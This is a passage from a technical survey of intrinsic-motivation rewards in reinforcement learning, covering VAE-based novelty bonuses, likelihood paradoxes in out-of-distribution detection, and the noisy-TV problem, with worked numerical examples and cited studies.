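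Liu and Liu trained BiGANs on photographs to check that scores fall with experience. Each training set held 5,000 images of one class and between 0 and 5,000 of another. The average score for test images of the second class fell as the number of training images of that class increased.

The researchers then compared several novelty scores on frames from two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. They trained each network on some of the frames from one room. A good score should be as low for that room's remaining frames as for the training frames, and clearly higher for frames from the other room. The VAE's reconstruction error separated the two rooms, but it was also higher for the familiar room's remaining frames than for the training frames, and this gap was larger than with any other method. The BiGAN score did best, but the comparison favours it somewhat because the researchers had chosen α to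 do well on the same measure.

The same problem appeared when agents used these scores as bonuses. Liu and Liu compared a VAE bonus with other methods, including random network distillation (RND), whose reward is a network's error in copying the output of a fixed random network. On Montezuma's Revenge and Gravitar, the VAE bonus earned less than RND, and its results varied more from run to run than those of any other method. Adventurer scored over 20% more than RND. On Solaris, no bonus improved the agent's score unless the agent could start episodes from novel states it had stored. Liu and Liu attribute the VAE's poor results to its large error on all states, which gives the agent little guidance about where to go.

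### The KL term alone

Klissarov, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *Variational State Encoding as Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, use only the other half of the loss:

r_int(s) = KL(q(z|s)‖p(z))

This reward is based on the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution for the new frame from the prior. Calculating it doesn't require the decoder, although the VAE still needs the decoder for training. The training loop is otherwise the one that Massari and colleagues later adopted. At each step, the agent adds β times the KL divergence to the extrinsic reward. Every N steps, A2C updates its networks, and the VAE trains on the states collected since the last update.

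Klissarov and colleagues first tested the KL bonus on three MiniGrid tasks: DoorKey and MultiRoom with three and four rooms. They compared it with plain A2C and with A2C plus the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), whose bonus is the prediction error of a forward model. Both bonuses did much better than plain A2C, and the KL bonus also beat ICM in four-room MultiRoom and DoorKey.

They then repeated one task at four levels of randomness. ICM got worse as the randomness increased, while the agent with the KL bonus performed consistently. The researchers conclude that their method is robust to stochasticity, but they don't specify what they made random, referring only to "different degrees of randomness" in the environment. They explain that ICM has to predict the consequences of actions and the VAE does not, which suggests that the randomness affected what happened after an action.

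If so, the result is unsurprising. Suppose a door leads to the kitchen or the bedroom at random. A forward model will predict the wrong room about half the time, however long it trains. The VAE receives only familiar pictures of the two rooms, and its KL term doesn't depend on which room came before. Any bonus based on the current frame alone would have the same advantage. A television that keeps producing new pictures is a different test, and nothing in the paper indicates that the researchers tried it.

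The last experiments used simulated robots that learn to run, with frequent extrinsic reward. The baseline was DDPG, an algorithm for continuous movements. Over a million steps, the KL bonus doubled the final score of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and improved that of Hopper, a one-legged robot, but lowered that of Walker2d. Klissarov and colleagues suggest this is because Walker2d has to learn to walk without falling, whereas HalfCheetah can't fall and Hopper avoids falling more easily. They don't say how many runs they averaged, so these differences could partly be luck. The tasks also don't test the search for rare rewards, which was the main purpose of the bonus.

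Later systems have reused the reward. For example, *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Quadros, Silva and Alves, 2025) combines it with a reward from a language model.

### Is it Bayesian surprise?

Klissarov and colleagues present their reward as an approximation to Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi introduced that term for an observer with beliefs about which model of the world is correct. Barto and colleagues describe the surprise as the information gain about those models. Klissarov and colleagues replace beliefs about models with beliefs about a code for the current frame, and call this a "slight conceptual difference".

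The difference matters a great deal for exploration. Beliefs about a model build on earlier sightings, so each new sighting changes them less and the information gain shrinks. A VAE's prior over codes doesn't reflect earlier sightings, because it remains a standard normal distribution throughout training.

For a single code number, the reward is the KL penalty from the VAE's training objective:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

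Suppose the trained encoder maps a view of the cellar to μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. The reward is 3.8 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) on both the tenth visit and the ten-thousandth. A view of the corridor with μ = 0 and σ = 0.5 earns 0.3 nats every time. The formula doesn't include the number of visits. Training affects the reward only by changing μ and σ, so the reward stops changing once they settle.

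The reward can even rise as a state becomes familiar. For example, if the encoder learns to identify the corridor more precisely and σ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the reward rises from 0.3 to 1.8. An encoder that has learned nothing and returns the prior for every frame gives no reward, even if every frame is new.

The researchers have some support for their choice of name. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* also applies the term "Bayesian surprise" to beliefs about a hidden state, meaning whatever in the world caused the observation. It splits surprisal into two parts:

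−ln p(o) = KL(p(s|o)‖p(s)) + U

Here o is the observation, s is the hidden state, and U measures how poorly the inferred state accounts for the observation. This is the VAE loss with an ideal encoder, and the Bayesian surprise is its KL term. But in that account, people stop being surprised by a repeated stimulus because their prior changes, a step that a VAE with a fixed prior leaves out. In the cellar example, if the code distribution after each sighting became the prior for the next, and the same evidence arrived each time, the KL divergence would drop from 3.8 on the first sighting to 0.10 on the second and 0.04 on the third.

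Research on active inference, a theory of perception and action, also separates inference about latent states from learning about a model's parameters. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* links Bayesian surprise to the former. According to *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, an agent seeking information about the current state looks for unambiguous observations, whereas one seeking information about the parameters tries actions whose uncertain outcomes could teach it about them. The KL reward resembles the first motive, since it grows when σ shrinks and the code becomes more certain. It could therefore fairly be called "Bayesian surprise about the code", but "Bayesian surprise" alone suggests a reward that fades with learning, which this one need not do.

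### Code length

The KL term measures how much information the encoder passes to the decoder. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) call its average the rate in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*. The rate is the average extra message length needed to send a code drawn from the encoder's distribution using a system designed for the prior instead of for that distribution.

In an idealised VAE, the KL term measures rarity exactly. In the earlier house with a corridor, a kitchen and a cellar, one frame in 1,000 shows the cellar. Suppose the encoder divides the space of codes into three regions, one per room, and the prior gives each region the same probability as its room. When the agent sees the cellar, the encoder returns the prior restricted to the cellar's region. The encoder's density there is 1,000 times the prior's, so the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.91. This equals the cellar's surprisal, and the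 same holds for the other two rooms. Like surprisal, the KL term stays high for a rare room even when the room is familiar.

Suppose instead that the decoder ignores the code and gives each room its correct probability. Sending information through the code would only add to the loss, so the trained encoder sends none. The KL term is then zero for all three rooms, and the whole surprisal is in the reconstruction term. Both VAEs describe the house perfectly and have the same total loss for each room, 6.91 for the cellar. An agent rewarded with the whole loss would therefore behave the same with either VAE, while an agent rewarded with the KL term would head for the cellar with the first and have no preference with the second. This may be why Massari and colleagues did better with the whole loss, although their short remark doesn't settle it.

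In practice, decoders do sometimes ignore the code. Alemi and colleagues built a small artificial problem in which a good code carries 0.5 nats of information about each observation. A VAE with a powerful decoder learned the distribution of the data almost perfectly, yet its average KL term was 0.0002 nats. They got essentially the same result from dozens of random starting points. A designer who uses the KL term as a reward therefore has to check that the decoder depends on the code.

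#### What the average reward consists of

The average KL term over all of the agent's frames splits into two parts:

average KL(q(z|s)‖p(z)) = I(s;z) + KL(q(z)‖p(z))

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes that results from pooling all the frames. I(s;z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the code reveals about which frame the encoder received. The other term is the mismatch between the pooled codes and the prior. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) gives a short proof. It writes the ratio inside the KL divergence as a product:

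q(z|s)/p(z) = [q(z|s)/q(z)] · [q(z)/p(z)]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum of two terms. Averaged over frames and codes, the first term is the mutual information and the second is the mismatch.

Neither part measures how new a frame is, and a useful VAE needs the mutual information to be well above zero. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, point out that an average KL near zero would make the code almost independent of the image. They trained VAEs on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and measured all three quantities, in nats:

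| Numbers in the code | Average KL | Mutual information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

The networks had already trained on these images, so an agent walking among them would find nothing new, but it would still collect about 20 nats per image from the larger models. The mutual information can't exceed ln 60,000, or 11.0 nats, and the two larger models almost reach this limit because their codes identify nearly every image individually. The limit rises with the number of images, so the average reward can grow as the agent explores. If the encoder tells all frames apart and each is equally common, the mutual information is 4.6 nats for 100 frames and 9.2 for 10,000.

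#### Why the bonus could still help

A reward that doesn't fade can help an agent if it is high in useful states. Klissarov and colleagues found that the KL term, which their agent received as a reward, was highest in hallways, when a door was in sight, and near the goal. They suggest that surprising states and useful states happen to coincide in these mazes.

This fits the idea of code length. Most views in MiniGrid consist of floor and wall, so a view with a door or a goal is unusual and tends to need a longer code. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for reaching landmarks, and it lasts long enough for the agent to learn the way. The PixelCNN bonus in Montezuma's Revenge similarly never quite faded at changes of scene. However, the agent can also collect a steady reward by standing in front of a door, so β has to be small enough for the goal to be worth more. In a maze with unusual pictures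 on the walls of dead ends, the same bonus would lead the agent to the pictures. Klissarov and colleagues mention a related weakness, that VAEs tend to encode image details irrelevant to the task.

### A VAE that predicts the next frame

All the VAE rewards so far depend on single frames, but others also use the agent's actions. Some systems only use a VAE's codes as inputs to a separate forward model. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead turns the VAE itself into a forward model, the Variational Dynamic Model (VDM).

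An ordinary forward network makes one prediction. If a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can turn left or right at a fork, the prediction with the smallest average error is a blur of both outcomes, which never occurs. VDM uses the code z to represent which outcome happened. It consists of three networks:

- The prior network, p(z|s,a), gives the distribution of codes to expect from the current state and action.
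- The posterior network, q(z|s,a,s′), also receives the next state s′ and gives the distribution of codes that fit what happened.
- The generative network, p(s′|s,a,z), predicts the next state from the state, the action and a code.

The networks train together to maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of the transition:

log p(s′|s,a) ≥ E[log p(s′|s,a,z)] − KL(q(z|s,a,s′)‖p(z|s,a))

The posterior network sees the target it is meant to help predict, so good predictions from its codes show little on their own. The KL term penalizes any information in the codes beyond what the prior network predicted. Some researchers use this KL term alone as a bonus. It differs from the reward of Klissarov and colleagues because the prior here is learned and depends on the situation. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves the KL term out of the reward.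 Its VAE compresses features of the next frame together with the action, and the reward is the error in reconstructing those features.

#### An upper bound on surprisal

The reward that Bai and colleagues want is the surprisal of the transition, −log p(s′|s,a), which they can't compute exactly. They draw k codes from the posterior network and calculate a weight for each:

w = p(s′|s,a,z) · p(z|s,a) / q(z|s,a,s′)

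On average, w equals the true probability p(s′|s,a). The reward is the negative logarithm of the mean weight:

r_k = −E[log((w₁ + … + w_k)/k)]

The researchers prove that the reward r_k, which uses k codes, is never below the surprisal and never increases as k grows. If the weights are bounded, r_k converges to the surprisal. For example, suppose the true probability is 0.2, which gives a surprisal of 1.61, and each weight is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal chance. The reward is then 1.75 with one code, 1.68 with two and 1.62 with ten. Bai and colleagues use ten codes because learning was unstable with one.

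The agent trains without any extrinsic reward. A fixed random network first reduces each observation to 512 numbers. At every step, VDM calculates the reward for the transition. At the end of each episode, the agent updates its policy, and VDM takes three training steps on the transitions the agent collected. The reward for a transition falls as VDM learns to predict it, but randomness in the environment limits how far the reward can fall.

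Bai and colleagues give the example of a chain of handwritten digits in which a 0 always leads to a 1, and a 1 leads to any digit from 2 to 9 with equal probability. The trained VDM produced all eight digits about equally often, in different handwriting and without blurring them together, so it had learned the rule. But the choice among eight digits still adds ln 8, about 2.1 nats, to the average surprisal of every step from a 1. They acknowledge that the reward is high in unexplored areas and in areas with complex or random dynamics.

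#### Results

Bai and colleagues compared VDM with ICM, with a similar bonus based on predicting random features, and with disagreement, which measures how far the predictions of several forward models differ. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents. VDM did best on most of 18 Atari games. With sticky actions, where the game repeats the agent's previous action with 25% probability, most of the other methods did much worse. VDM was hardly affected, and disagreement also continued to do well.

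This seems odd because the reward is high where outcomes are random. A likely explanation is that sticky actions add some randomness almost everywhere, which raises the reward in most places and gives the agent little reason to prefer one over another. The experiment is therefore good evidence that VDM can learn noisy dynamics, but it doesn't test whether a single random object would hold the agent's attention.

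In another experiment, a real robot arm trained with VDM learned to explore a table with three objects on it. After 500 episodes, the arm was given objects it had not seen in training and touched them in 55% of its steps, compared with 43% for disagreement and 2% for random movement. VDM used 2.7 million trainable parameters, while disagreement used 26.5 million.

To test whether the learned prior mattered, the researchers replaced it with the standard normal prior of an ordinary VAE. The posterior network is then penalized for departing from a prior that contains no information about the current state or action. This version did as well as VDM on the game Alien but significantly worse on Breakout.

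## Does a low likelihood mean that a state is new?

Rewards based on a VAE's loss assume that the model assigns high probability to familiar states and low probability to new ones. *Multimodal Reward Shaping for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, uses a VAE's reconstruction error to measure lifelong novelty, on the grounds that the error is high for states the agent has rarely seen. This assumption fails for a rare state whose surprisal stays high long after the state has become familiar to the agent. A model can also assign higher probability to states it has never seen than to the states it trained on, even if nothing in the environment is random.

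Most of the evidence comes from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. Researchers there usually speak of likelihood, meaning the probability or density that a model assigns to an observation. High likelihood means low surprisal.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. A flow model is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers through reversible steps, so its density can be computed exactly. The researchers then used Glow to score photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. Each score was in bits per dimension, which is the surprisal in bits divided by the number of values in the image,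 here 3,072.

New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. The model therefore assigned higher probability to the house numbers, although its training data contained none. The difference of about one bit per value adds up to about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats, for the whole image. An agent rewarded with surprisal would receive much less reward for its first house number than for another photograph of a frog.

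The same thing happened with a Glow model trained on grey images of clothing, which scored 2.96 on new clothing images and 1.83 on handwritten digits. PixelCNN and a VAE also gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods in both comparisons. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and the house numbers had higher likelihoods than the photographs at every stage of training. However, a model trained on house numbers does not give the photographs higher likelihoods.

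*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) repeated the comparison with all three kinds of model. The table gives each model's average surprisal, in bits per dimension, after training on CIFAR-10.

| Images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| House numbers | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| Single-colour images | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

AUROC measures how well surprisal works as a novelty score. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The VAE's surprisal had an AUROC of 0.193 on house numbers and 0.008 on handwritten digits, far worse than guessing. On two collections of photographs with textures similar to CIFAR-10's, the AUROC was 0.49 and 0.47, so surprisal carried almost no information about which images were new.

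Leaving out the KL term doesn't solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues found that their VAEs reconstructed unfamiliar images, including house numbers, surprisingly well. Bonuses based on reconstruction error rely on models reconstructing unfamiliar inputs poorly, which didn't hold for these images.

### The influence of simplicity

The pixel values of the house-number images have roughly the same mean as those of the photographs but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues showed with an approximate calculation that this alone should give the house numbers a higher likelihood under a restricted version of Glow, whatever its trained parameters. As a check, they moved the pixels of both collections closer to mid-grey, and the likelihood of both rose.

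*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) measured an image's simplicity by how small a file it compresses to. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood across twelve image collections was below −0.9. The researchers also averaged images of random pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose as the blocks grew.

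This suggests a correction, which is to subtract the compressed size L(x) from the surprisal, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S means that the model describes the image worse than a general-purpose compressor does. Using S with Glow raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. Xiao and colleagues tried S with a VAE and got 0.912 for house numbers, but random pixels scored as more familiar than photographs. A VAE's likelihoods for different kinds of images are closer together than Glow's, so differences in file size can easily outweigh the differences in likelihood.

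If the bias towards simple images also applies to images from an agent's camera, a bare cellar the agent has never entered could produce a smaller bonus than a cluttered kitchen it visits every day.

### Typical sets

A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, even though it gives house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* by distinguishing density from probability. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with a very high density can still have almost no probability if it is small enough.

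Consider a model of 42-by-42 frames that gives each of the 1,764 pixels an independent standard normal distribution. The log-density of a frame x is

log p(x) = −882 log 2π − ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. For the all-zero frame, this sum is zero. For a random draw from the model, each squared value averages 1, so the sum is about 1,764. The all-zero frame therefore has a log-density about 882 nats higher than a typical draw.

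But the model practically never produces the all-zero frame. Draws from the model lie at a distance close to √1,764 = 42 from that frame, with over 99% between 40 and 44. The chance of a draw closer than 29 is below 10⁻⁷³. Nearly all draws fall in a region called the typical set, and the all-zero frame is far outside it. An agent using this model would give the all-zero frame the smallest surprisal bonus of any frame, although the agent has surely never seen anything like it.

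The same thing happens with ordinary probabilities. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, with a surprisal of 511 nats. A typical sequence has about 600 heads and a higher surprisal of 673 nats, even though 1,000 heads in a row would look unfamiliar to anyone who saw it.

Nalisnick and colleagues therefore propose to flag images whose surprisal is too low as well as too high. Their test compares the average surprisal of a batch of images with the average on the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, and wrongly flagged about 1% of batches of familiar images. With a VAE trained on clothing, it flagged 37% of two-image batches of handwritten digits and 94% of ten-image batches.

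The test is weakest on single frames, which are what an agent has to score, but the agent could pool consecutive frames because a new room usually stays in view for a while. Pooling doesn't help if unfamiliar images have the same average surprisal as familiar ones. For example, a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing gave images of printed letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches, even with 25 images in each.

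### High density in a thin region

Typical sets explain how a region can have high density but negligible probability. They don't explain why simple images in particular have high density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) relates this to local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change and still be the same kind of image. A picture of a blank wall might vary only in brightness, while a picture of a kitchen can vary in hundreds of ways.

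They illustrate the idea with a three-dimensional model with two clusters. The familiar data form a flat disc, wide in two directions and extremely thin in the third. The other cluster is a needle, wide in one direction and extremely thin in the other two. Suppose the spread is 1 in the wide directions and 10⁻⁷ in the thin ones, and the needle has a total probability of one in a million. The density at the centre of the needle is then ten times that at the centre of the disc, because the needle's small probability is concentrated in a far smaller volume.

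This also explains why the unfamiliar images that get high density are simpler than the training images. Simpler images occupy a smaller volume, so the model can give them high density without ever generating them. If it gave high density to the larger volume of more complex images, their total probability would be large and the model would generate them.

The geometry makes the error possible but doesn't explain why a model would place density on images it wasn't trained on. Earlier research found that flow models focus on local patterns, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which simple images also have. Kamkari and colleagues use this finding as their explanation and suspect that other kinds of model behave similarly.

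Their detector classifies an image as familiar only if its likelihood is high and its estimated local dimension isn't low. It matched or beat the best existing methods that used the same trained models. An agent using this detector would have to estimate both the likelihood and the local dimension of every frame.

### Later evidence

The problem persists in better models. Kamkari and colleagues found it in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, as well as in flows. Work on a remedy continues in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still cites the paradox as a reason for new methods.

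Researchers disagree about whether likelihood itself is the problem. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is computing it on pixels. They passed images through a network trained on other data and fitted a diffusion model to its outputs. The model's likelihoods then distinguished out-of-distribution images about as well as the best other methods.

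*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that modelling the data well and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different goals that can conflict. In one experiment, a Gaussian model got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the researchers worsened its fit to the training data. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) similarly reports that partly trained flow models detect unfamiliar inputs at least as well as fully trained ones, and in most cases better.

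These results are compatible. A good representation can make likelihood useful for detecting new states, but a better fit to the data does not guarantee that likelihood will be useful. The remedy of Ding and colleagues also requires a network that already extracts suitable features, but an agent in an unfamiliar world may have to learn its features from the same frames it is judging for novelty.

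### The same states in different coordinates

A density has a further weakness, which even a perfect model can't remove. Suppose a robot moves along a track one metre long and spends equal time everywhere. Its position x is uniform between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 at every point. Now suppose that its sensor records y = x² instead. The density of y is

p(y) = p(x)/|dy/dx| = 1/(2√y)

At x = 0.2, the sensor reads 0.04 and the density is 2.5. At x = 0.9, it reads 0.81 and the density is about 0.56. The robot has spent equally long near both positions, but the surprisal is −0.92 at the first and 0.59 at the second. A surprisal bonus would draw the robot towards the far end of the track only because squaring spreads out the readings there.

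Le Lan and Dinh (2020) generalize this argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. An invertible change of coordinates neither adds nor removes information, so it shouldn't affect which observations count as unusual. But under weak assumptions, there is a change of this kind that makes the density the same everywhere, and others can reverse which of any two points has the higher density. The typicality test also fails, because when the density is constant, every point has exactly the average surprisal.

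Pixels are arguably not an arbitrary choice, since they reflect how cameras and eyes work. Le Lan and Dinh don't deny that a representation can carry useful knowledge, but they want designers to state that knowledge explicitly instead of treating density as a neutral measure of novelty.

The objection applies to densities, not to probabilities of discrete values. If each pixel takes one of 256 values, relabelling the values leaves the probability of every image unchanged. Xiao and colleagues' VAE used such pixels and still assigned house numbers the higher likelihood, so the choice of coordinates can't fully explain the paradox.

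### Why prediction gain is different

Prediction gain, the rise in log-probability when the model trains on an observation once more, compares the same point before and after training. Let p be the density before and p′ the density after. Changing from x to y divides both by the same factor, which cancels:

log[p′(x)/|dy/dx|] − log[p(x)/|dy/dx|] = log p′(x) − log p(x)

Suppose one more visit to x = 0.2 raises the density there from 1 to 1.1. In the sensor's coordinates, the density rises from 2.5 to 2.75. The prediction gain is ln 1.1, or 0.095, in both cases.

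The approximate pseudo-count, 1/(e^PG − 1), is then 10 in both sets of coordinates. The exact formula fails because it contains the term 1 − ρ′, which makes sense only when ρ′ is a probability. With these densities, the exact formula gives −1 in one set of coordinates and −17.5 in the other.

It is less clear whether prediction gain also avoids the bias towards simple images. Likelihood regret, a method from Xiao and colleagues, offers some encouragement because it also measures an improvement instead of a level. It measures how much an image's ELBO rises after refitting the encoder to that image alone, with the decoder fixed. This raised the AUROC from 0.193 to 0.875 for house numbers and from 0.008 to 0.998 for handwritten digits.

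Refitting the decoder too, however, lowered the AUROC for house numbers back to 0.195. A full VAE can adapt to almost any single image, so the improvement no longer separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Computing prediction gain in a VAE would also update both networks, though usually by one small step instead of many. Whether one step is small enough to avoid the problem is an open question.

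### What is a count in a continuous space?

Bellemare and colleagues derived pseudo-counts for a countable set of states, where the true count is well defined. In a continuous space, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same point, so a count has to mean the number of visits nearby, which requires a definition of "nearby".

A simple density model shows the effect of this choice. Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 positions spread evenly along the track, and the model estimates the density at a point from the share of positions within a window around it. With a window 0.1 wide, about 100 positions fall inside the window and the approximate pseudo-count is 111. With a window 0.01 wide, the approximate pseudo-count is 10. Both values are reasonable, but they lead to very different bonuses.

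The window also makes the pseudo-count depend on the coordinates again. If the model is built on the sensor readings, a window 0.01 wide contains about 25 past readings around 0.04 but fewer than 6 around 0.81. The pseudo-counts are about 26 and 6, although the robot has spent equal time near both positions. The factor cancels completely when the same model is translated into new coordinates, but a model trained in the new coordinates generalises differently, and its prediction gain differs too.

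A neural network has no explicit window. How widely it generalises depends on its architecture, learning rate and previous training, and may vary from one part of the space to another. No general result establishes what count the network's prediction gain represents. One alternative is to define similarity between states explicitly. *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (2020) learns a compact representation in which states with similar dynamics lie close together, and rewards the agent for reaching states far from those it has visited. The quality of the learned representation limits how good this bonus can be.

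### Comparisons with true visit counts

The most direct test is to record how often an agent visits each state and compare those counts with the bonus. Few studies do this. In the grid experiment where PixelCNN's bonus failed to follow the true counts, Lobel and colleagues also tested RND, a bonus based on copying a fixed random network. RND's bonus followed the true counts better than PixelCNN's, but with much more scatter than the bonus from their Coin Flip Network, and it shrank too quickly for squares the agent had visited often. Agents using RND still earned about as much reward as those using the Coin Flip Network, so a bonus can be useful without being an accurate count.

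No published study appears to compare a VAE's likelihood or reconstruction error on the first visit to a state with its value on the hundredth. The closest is Liu and Liu's test on two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, which only compares a familiar room with an unfamiliar one.

The claim that a VAE bonus overlooks simple new states is therefore an inference from studies of image collections, and it may not fully apply to an agent exploring a game. The collections differ more from one another than most rooms in a game do, and the models in those studies stayed fixed during testing, whereas an agent's VAE keeps training on what the agent sees. But similarity between rooms could make new ones harder to detect, since the VAE's likelihood was no better than guessing when the unfamiliar photographs had familiar textures. Continued training can also cause errors. *Unlocking the Power of Representations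 in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) warns that learned density models adapt slowly and forget, so a room the agent explored long ago could look new again even though its true visit count never falls.

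## Why does noise hold the attention of an agent that seeks novelty or surprise?

A density model can give low surprisal to a state the agent has never seen. Randomness causes the opposite error, because the surprisal of a random event doesn't fall however often the agent observes it. Researchers noticed this problem almost as soon as they built the first agents rewarded for surprise.

### From 1991 to the noisy TV

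Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first agent rewarded for prediction errors to 1990. Its controller earned reward in proportion to the errors of a forward model, so as the predictions improved, the controller turned to situations that the model still got wrong. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) presented this design.

In the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) identified the flaw in rewarding prediction errors. If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there, so the controller keeps collecting reward even though the model can't be expected to improve. The paper also points out that some parts of the environment follow a rule so complicated that the model learns it very slowly, and an agent would do better to start with the easy parts. Schmidhuber proposed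 rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of the errors.

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent in front of a screen of white noise, which is unpredictable, impossible to compress and uninteresting.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), interest in rewarding one-step prediction errors revived in 2017 with ICM. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), which introduced ICM, lists randomness among the challenges for such rewards. The randomness can come from the environment or from the agent's imprecise movements.

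The name "noisy TV" spread in 2018 through two papers by overlapping teams. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) already calls it a common thought experiment. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) defines it as an agent's attraction to local sources of randomness when the agent is rewarded for the errors of its forward model. A coin flip or a TV showing white noise would attract such an agent. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk et al., 2018) describes a hypothetical agent in a maze with a remote control, and calls the result "couch-potato" behaviour. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still describes robust exploration amid noise as an open problem.

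### What learning can't remove

In the earlier example of a coin, the average surprisal consisted of an entropy and a KL divergence. The same holds for any random outcome x. Let p(x) be its true probability and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The surprisal of x then splits into two parts:

−log q(x) = −log p(x) + log[p(x)/q(x)]

Now average both sides over the outcomes, each weighted by its true probability. The average of −log p(x) is the entropy H(p), and the average of the other part is the KL divergence from the truth to the model:

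E[−log q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Training can reduce only the KL divergence, so the agent's average reward never falls below the entropy. Burda and colleagues conclude that even an agent with a perfect forward model will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

Suppose a TV shows one of ten pictures, each with probability 1/10, whenever the agent presses a button. Early in training, the forward model gives one picture a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The average surprisal is then 4.15 nats per press, of which 1.85 is the KL divergence and 2.30 is the entropy, ln 10. With more presses, the KL divergence falls to zero, but the average surprisal never falls below the entropy of 2.30 nats.

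An unexplored room may well give a higher reward than the TV at first. But if the rest of the maze is predictable, its surprisal falls towards zero as the model learns, while the TV's reward stays at 2.30. The TV therefore becomes more attractive relative to the rest of the maze as the agent learns.

The designer can try to make the extrinsic reward outweigh the bonus from the TV. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that presses the button forever collects a discounted bonus of 2.30/0.01, or 230 nats. If β is 0.01, this is worth 2.3, more than twice as much as a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent would prefer the TV even if it knew the way to the goal. Lowering β below about 0.004 makes the goal the better choice, but it also shrinks the bonus for new rooms by the same factor, and that bonus was supposed to lead the agent to the goal.

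### Noise that repeats and noise that doesn't

An agent with a count bonus responds differently to the same TV. After n presses, it has seen each of the ten pictures about n/10 times, so the bonus 1/√N is about √(10/n). After 1,000 presses the bonus is about 0.1, compared with 0.03 for a single still picture. The randomness makes the bonus about three times as large, but it still shrinks toward zero as the agent keeps pressing.

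Surprisal under a density model doesn't fade either, even though the model doesn't condition on earlier observations. If the agent only watches the TV, each of the ten pictures makes up a tenth of the agent's history and has a surprisal of 2.30 nats. If the agent watches only part of the time, each picture is rarer and its surprisal is higher.

Exact counting also fails on static. A frame of 42 by 42 pixels with eight grey levels has 1,764 pixels of three bits each. If every pixel is random, the frame carries 5,292 bits (3,668 nats), and there are about 10^1593 equally likely frames. The agent almost never sees the same frame twice, so it keeps receiving the full bonus for a first visit.

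Whether noise repeats depends on how long the agent trains. In some of their tests, Hou and colleagues replace the agent's view with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 pictures. An agent that triggers this a few thousand times sees hardly any photograph twice, so in practice the noise doesn't repeat, but it would after several million views.

Whether noise stays novel also depends on what the agent counts. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30-by-30 grid in which the agent's position is always known, but every visit to the right half produces 200 new random bits. That half has 450 positions, which soon become familiar, but 2²⁰⁰ possible observations. The paper therefore tests two versions of the RND bonus, one that receives the position and one that receives the bits.

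### The pseudo-count for static

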